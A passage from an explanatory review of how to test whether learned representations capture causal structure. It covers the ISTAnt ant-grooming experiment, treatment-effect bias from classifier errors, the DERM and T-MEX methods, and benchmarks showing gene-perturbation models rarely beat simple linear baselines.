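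Their results also suggest that a low score on the orbit test need not mean that a model learned only disconnected rules. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit, and vice versa. A model that represents orbits as ellipses could therefore have all this information and still extrapolate badly on tasks that are simple only in Newton's variables. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model specified in advance.

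The models given more past positions represented ellipses best, and they predicted orbits more accurately than the models that represented forces best. Choosing a model by its prediction accuracy would therefore favour the one further from the mechanism. The ranking could reverse after an intervention. If a passing star knocked a planet onto a new path, an ellipse fitted to 100 earlier positions would be wrong, while a model that used only the last two positions could soon predict correctly again. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would do better in unfamiliar situations.

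## Can a randomised experiment replace the missing causal annotations?

Some real datasets have no causal annotations but come from randomised experiments, so researchers can make estimating the treatment's causal effect the downstream task. They estimate the effect using a representation, then compare the result with the estimate they get from careful human annotation.

Suppose biologists treat half of a group of animals, chosen at random, and film them all to learn whether the treatment makes them groom more. Let T be 1 for a treated animal and 0 for an untreated one, and let Y be 1 if a frame shows grooming and 0 if it doesn't. The average treatment effect (ATE), the mean difference in outcome that the treatment causes, is

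ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)] = E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0].

The second step holds because random assignment removes any common cause of treatment and grooming. If treated animals groom in 30% of frames and untreated animals in 20%, the effect is 10 percentage points.

Labelling every frame by hand is slow, so the biologists might use a classifier. If grooming occurs in 30% of treated frames and 20% of untreated ones, a classifier that mislabels 10% of frames at random will label 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of treated frames and 26% of untreated ones as grooming. The estimated effect is then 8 points instead of 10. Other patterns of error can distort the estimate more, or not at all.

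| Classifier's errors | Accuracy | Treated | Untreated | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Random, 10% of frames in both groups | 90% | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
| Only false positives in treated, only false negatives in untreated | 90% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| The reverse | 90% | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| Equal numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group | 80% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

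The least accurate classifier gives the right answer, while a classifier with 90% accuracy can triple the effect or reverse its sign.

Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, define the treatment effect bias of a classifier f as its average error under treatment minus its average error under control:

TEB = (E[f(X) | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 1)]) − (E[f(X) | do(T = 0)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]).

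They prove that a classifier with error rate ε can have a bias as large as ε divided by the smaller group's share of the data. With equal groups, the maximum is 2ε, or 20 points in this example, and the classifier that yields the 30-point estimate has that much bias. If only a fifth of the frames showed treated animals, the bias could reach 50 points.

A classifier's errors can correlate with the treatment for ordinary reasons. If the treatment leaves a visible residue, and treated animals groomed more in the training videos, the classifier may be more likely to predict grooming when the residue is visible. Such errors can bias the effect estimate, so a correct estimate is some evidence that spurious features did not distort the predictions. It is little evidence that the representation recovered the causal factors, because the classifier only has to measure one factor and errors can cancel.

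### The ant experiment

Cadei and colleagues built a real dataset of this kind, ISTAnt. Ants pick dirt and infectious particles off their nestmates. To test whether two types of microparticle trigger different amounts of this grooming, biologists filmed groups of three ants. They applied one of the two particle types at random to one ant in each group and marked the other two with blue or orange paint. People who did not know the treatments annotated 44 ten-minute videos. The effect computed from these annotations serves as the ground truth.

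The researchers then pretended that most of the annotations were missing. They trained small networks on frozen representations from six pretrained image encoders, used these networks to label the remaining frames, and estimated the effect. In all, they trained 6,480 models, varying the encoder, the classifier's settings, and the number and choice of annotated videos.

Above 90% balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on grooming and non-grooming frames), accuracy no longer correlated with bias in the estimated effect. Some models above 95% misestimated the effect by as much as 50%. The effect is small, about 20 seconds of grooming per video, or 3 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the bias could be as large as 10 points, so high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that the estimate has the right sign.

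The next table covers 1,620 models trained with few annotations. It gives the rank correlation between several measures and the size of the bias on the full dataset. For accuracy, a correlation of −1 would be ideal.

| Measure | Correlation with size of bias |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation data | −0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy on validation data | −0.42 |
| Accuracy on the full dataset | −0.31 |
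| Balanced accuracy on the full dataset | −0.39 |
| Size of bias on validation data | 0.56 |

More accurate models tended to have less bias, so Cadei and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy is not a proxy for a good causal estimate is a little strong. But even accuracy measured on every frame predicted the bias less well than a rough estimate of the bias from a small validation set. In the most realistic setting, the model with the lowest validation bias underestimated the effect by 11%, while the model with the highest validation accuracy underestimated it by 18%.

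Three other choices mattered:

- Which videos people annotated. With few annotations, choosing videos at random gave less bias than choosing whole batches or certain positions in the filming box.
- Which encoder the model used. MAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, did clearly worse than the others. The researchers suspect that it attends to the background, since ants occupy few pixels.
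- Whether the model rounded its probabilities to 0 or 1. Rounding increased the bias.

Rounding predicted probabilities to yes-or-no labels can bias the estimated effect even when the probabilities are perfect. Suppose ambiguous frames show grooming 40% of the time and clear frames 10% of the time. If two thirds of treated frames are ambiguous but only one third of untreated ones are, the average probability of grooming is 30% for treated frames and 20% for untreated ones, which gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points. But both 40% and 10% are below 50%, so rounding labels every frame "not grooming" and the estimated effect is zero.

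Cadei and colleagues did not initially use ISTAnt to test any method meant to identify causal factors. They explain that some of these methods would require intervening on the grooming itself, and others need pairs of frames matched by behaviour, which nobody could assemble without already knowing the behaviour. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) later used the dataset as a case study for training methods that seek invariant representations.

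### Estimating the effect without annotations

The 2024 study still needed some annotated videos from the experiment. In *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them. They ran a similar ant experiment with different treatments, lighting and nests, recorded it with a lower-quality system, and annotated it. They trained classifiers on this data, then estimated the effect in ISTAnt from the classifiers' predictions alone.

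For this to work, it is enough that the classifier g is conditionally calibrated, which means that its errors average to zero for each value of the treatment and of any other variable used in the estimate:

E[Y − g(X) | Z] = 0,

where Z holds those variables. In the grooming example, g would have to report 30% for treated animals and 20% for untreated ones. Calibration on one experiment may not carry over to the next, however. A classifier could recognise a dish by the pen marks on the floor, learn that its ants rarely groom, and repeat that answer when the same dish holds a treated group.

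The researchers therefore try to train a representation φ that contains no information about Z beyond what the behaviour reveals: I(φ(X); Z | Y) = 0. They compare this to blinding a human observer. Blinding prevents the largest biases but doesn't guarantee that the estimated effect is the right size. A classifier that errs at random on 10% of frames is blind in this sense, but it shrinks a 10-point effect to 8 points. Getting the size right also requires video that shows the behaviour clearly enough to predict it almost perfectly.

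Their training method, Deconfounded Empirical Risk Minimization (DERM), gives each training frame a weight, so that the behaviour no longer correlates with the settings. If the grooming example were the training data, the weights would be:

| | Grooming | Not grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 1.89 | 0.81 |
| Untreated | 2.16 | 0.54 |

After weighting, half the frames in each group show grooming, so the treatment no longer helps to predict it.

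On ISTAnt, ordinary training consistently underestimated the effect or missed it. IRM and VREx, which use invariance penalties, did better but sometimes failed. DERM was the only method whose estimates agreed acceptably with the human annotations for all five encoders tested, and it never gave the wrong sign. DERM therefore succeeded on data whose factors nobody controlled, but the test covered only one effect in one experiment.

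Cadei and colleagues also used coloured digits with a known effect. The table gives the average bias over 50 repetitions, with a linear effect in the new experiments.

| Method | Same distribution | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| VREx | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| IRM | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| DERM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

DERM helps greatly under a mild shift but much less under a severe one, where its assumption that every outcome occurs under every setting holds less well. It is also the worst method when there is no shift, possibly because reweighting changes how common each outcome appears to be.

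As the researchers acknowledge, nobody can verify calibration or blindness in the new experiment without annotations. An audit could check calibration by having people label n random frames from each group. If the classifier errs on 10% of frames, the standard error of the estimated bias is about √(0.2/n), or 1 percentage point when n = 2,000. Measuring the effect equally precisely from human labels alone would take about 3,700 frames per group, so the classifier would save almost half the labelling. Both frame counts would be higher in practice because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

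### Causal validity and T-MEX

A representation can be good enough for one causal question and not for another. Yao and colleagues define this kind of validity in the paper that criticised R² and MCC. They call learned variables Ẑ causally valid for a question if putting them in place of the true variables Z in the formula g that answers it gives the same answer, so that g(Z) = g(Ẑ).

Rescaling matters under this definition, although identifiability allows it. Suppose Y := aT + e, and an encoder outputs α₁T and α₂Y. The encoder has recovered both variables up to rescaling, but the effect computed from its outputs is (α₂/α₁)a instead of a. An encoder that measures a treatment or an outcome must therefore get the units right, which usually takes labelled examples.

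A confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, is less demanding. Suppose keepers treat more animals on warm days, when animals also groom more. Researchers can correct for temperature W by comparing animals on equally warm days and averaging the results:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E_W[E(Y | W, T = t)].

Grouping the days by any invertible function of temperature produces the same groups as temperature itself, so the answer is the same. The encoder could even blend temperature with humidity, if both are confounders and the blend is invertible. Estimating an effect may therefore require either less or more than full recovery of the factors.

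T-MEX, the test-based measurement exclusivity score, checks whether each learned variable measures only the factors it should:

1. Write down which true factors each learned variable is supposed to measure.
2. For each learned variable Ẑ_j and true factor Z_i, test whether Ẑ_j is independent of Z_i once all the other true factors are known.
3. Count the pairs for which the test result differs from the expected one.

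The best score is 0. A coordinate that measures only the light can still have a high R² for a correlated factor such as the coat, but once we know the light, also knowing the coat should not help predict the coordinate. If it does, the coordinate also encodes information about the coat.

Yao and colleagues tested the score in the same simulation that had produced their misleading R² values. It has five variables, each with its own standard Gaussian noise:

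W := noise, T := W + noise, Y := W + T + noise, Z₂ := W + Y + noise, Z₃ := W + Z₂ + noise.

The true effect of T on Y is 1, but ignoring the confounder W gives an estimate of 1.5. T and Y are observed directly, while an encoder has to extract W from observations that mix it with Z₂ and Z₃. The researchers compared a fully trained encoder (A), one stopped after 51 training steps (B), and a corrupted copy of A whose output also includes 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃ (C).

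| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for W | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

T-MEX detects both unwanted variables in C, whereas R² makes C look good. C predicts the confounder well and the other two variables less well than A does, so by R² it might even seem more exclusive than A. One of the unwanted variables, Z₂, is an effect of the outcome, and correcting for an effect of the outcome distorts the estimate. The R² values for C match an output of −W + 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃, and a linear correction with that output gives an effect of about 1.22. A's T-MEX score of 0.12 is close to the 0.10 expected from false alarms alone, with two tests at the 5% level.

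Yao and colleagues found that the bias in the estimated effect rose with T-MEX, but they compared only three encoders. T-MEX also counts unwanted dependences without measuring their size, so with enough data, a trace of Z₂ too small to matter would count as much as a large one. The tests could miss a serious dependence if there were too little data.

T-MEX was also applied to 2,400 classifiers trained on ISTAnt, considering only those with accuracy above 80%. The only test that could distinguish these models was whether the prediction Ŷ is independent of the treatment T given the true behaviour Y (Ŷ ⊥ T | Y). The models that passed had higher average accuracy, and their effect estimates clustered more closely around the truth. The difference in bias was statistically significant (p = 0.0047), but the p-value probably overstates the evidence because all the models used the same encoder and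 the same 44 videos, and many differed only in their random seed.

The grooming example shows why the score should track bias but can't track it perfectly. The middle columns give the chance that a classifier predicts "grooming", with treated animals first. The T-MEX column assumes plenty of data.

| Classifier's errors | Frame shows grooming | Frame shows no grooming | T-MEX | Estimated effect |
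|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of frames | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 0 | 8 points |
| False positives in treated, false negatives in untreated | 100%, 50% | 14%, 0% | 1 | 30 points |
| Equal numbers of each in both groups | 67%, 50% | 14%, 12.5% | 1 | 10 points |

When the score is 0, errors can't favour one group, but they can still shrink the estimated effect. A score of 1 means there is a risk of bias, though the errors may cancel.

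T-MEX also needs samples in which researchers know both the true variables and the learned ones. Simulations and controlled systems such as the light tunnel provide both, but for ISTAnt somebody had to annotate the grooming. The annotated sample can be less representative than the one needed to measure bias directly, as long as the way it was selected doesn't change the dependence between predictions, treatment and behaviour.

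### Predicting the results of new interventions

In genetics, researchers can test a model against thousands of interventions. They use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to suppress or activate a chosen gene in a cell, then measure the expression (level of activity) of thousands of other genes. Nobody has to annotate hidden factors, because the researchers know which gene they targeted and can measure the response. They train a model on some of the interventions, use it to predict the response to others, and compare its predictions with the measurements.

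*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used this design to introduce GEARS, a neural network that draws on known relations between genes. GEARS outperformed three alternatives: an earlier deep-learning model called CPA, a prediction of no change, and a method that spreads each effect along an inferred gene network. None of the three was a baseline that always predicts the average response to the alterations in the training data.

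Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared GEARS, CPA and five foundation models with such simple rules. The foundation models had learned representations from large collections of single-cell data, in most cases millions of cells. In the first test, each model saw the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of 62 new pairs. The additive baseline just adds the two single effects:

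prediction for A and B together = response to A + response to B − control.

If a gene's expression is 2 in unaltered cells, 3 after activating A and 2.5 after activating B, the additive baseline predicts 3.5 after activating both. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline. The baseline can't predict interactions, where the joint effect of a pair differs from the sum of their separate effects, so a model that had learned how genes work together should have had an advantage in finding them. But none of the deep models found interactions better than a second baseline that always predicts no change.

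The second test used single genes that were not altered in the training data. No deep model consistently beat the average training response or a linear model. When the representations learned by GEARS and two foundation models were used in the linear model, it did as well as or better than GEARS and scGPT, one of the foundation models, did with their own decoders, so those decoders added little. But the foundation models' representations did not consistently beat representations computed from the training data alone. The best results came from a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell, so data from interventions helped more than the much larger collections of ordinary cells used to train the foundation models.

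This is strong evidence that these models had not learned a general account of how genes influence one another. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but developers had originally reported success on them. The researchers also asked the models' developers to review their code.

The main reply is that the scores are flawed. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the negative findings largely to limitations in the metrics. *Diversity by Design* (2025) explains that the real signal is diluted, which pushes models towards the same prediction for every alteration. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by 2 units and the rest don't change. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.08. A model that predicts every gene correctly on average, but with random errors of 0.3 units, has an error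 of 0.09, so it appears worse. If only the 20 responsive genes count, the error is 4 for predicting no change and 0.09 for the model.

*Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, a blog post, describes the proposed remedy, which weights genes by how strongly they respond. But if unresponsive genes had zero weight, a model that predicted a change of 2 in all 1,000 genes would get a perfect score. The criticism also doesn't overturn the first test, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found the same overall result when they scored only the genes that changed most. And beating an uninformative baseline wouldn't show that a model can beat the additive rule, which is an informative one.

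Other scores can overstate a model's accuracy. A common one is the correlation between predicted and observed changes relative to unaltered cells. Many alterations cause a similar stress response, and such shared changes inflate the score (EMBL slides, 2025). If the shared response accounts for 64% of the variance across genes, a model that predicts it every time will have a correlation of 0.8, even with no information about which gene was altered. *Systema*, a proposed evaluation framework, found that simple averages of altered cells performed comparably to CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

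The ranking can depend on the score even when researchers know the true gene network. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes because the true network is often unknown for real cells. A model built on scGPT captured the main directions of the responses and kept the alterations distinguishable, but its error over all genes was larger than the error from predicting the average response. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models beat simple baselines.

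Even with a better score, we would still need to know how new the tested interventions are. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent decoder with three encoders. The altered genes in their test were new for one type of cell, though the model had seen alterations in three other types. They computed the correlation between predicted and observed changes for all the new alterations, and separately for those whose response was unlike any in the training data from the same cell type.

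| Predictor | All new alterations | Unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| Tahoe-x1 encoder with decoder | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Linear model on the same inputs | 0.398 | 0.159 |
| scGPT encoder with decoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| Linear model on the same inputs | 0.367 | 0.140 |

With Tahoe-x1, the decoder beat the linear model overall but lost to it on unfamiliar responses, where every predictor did badly. All the models accurately predicted the effect of suppressing RPL6, a gene for part of the cell's protein-making machinery, because the training data included related genes with similar effects. They failed on SNAPC5, which had no close match there. So a model may predict an unseen intervention correctly because its effect resembles that of a familiar one. To test for knowledge of mechanisms, researchers should report results separately for interventions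 whose effects differ from those in training.

Researchers can also reverse the question and try to identify the altered gene from the cell's response. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) describes a benchmark in which three models designed to predict responses, including GEARS and scGPT, performed close to chance at this task in new types of cell. The paper's linear method did better. It subtracts the shared response and compares what remains with the known effects of each gene.
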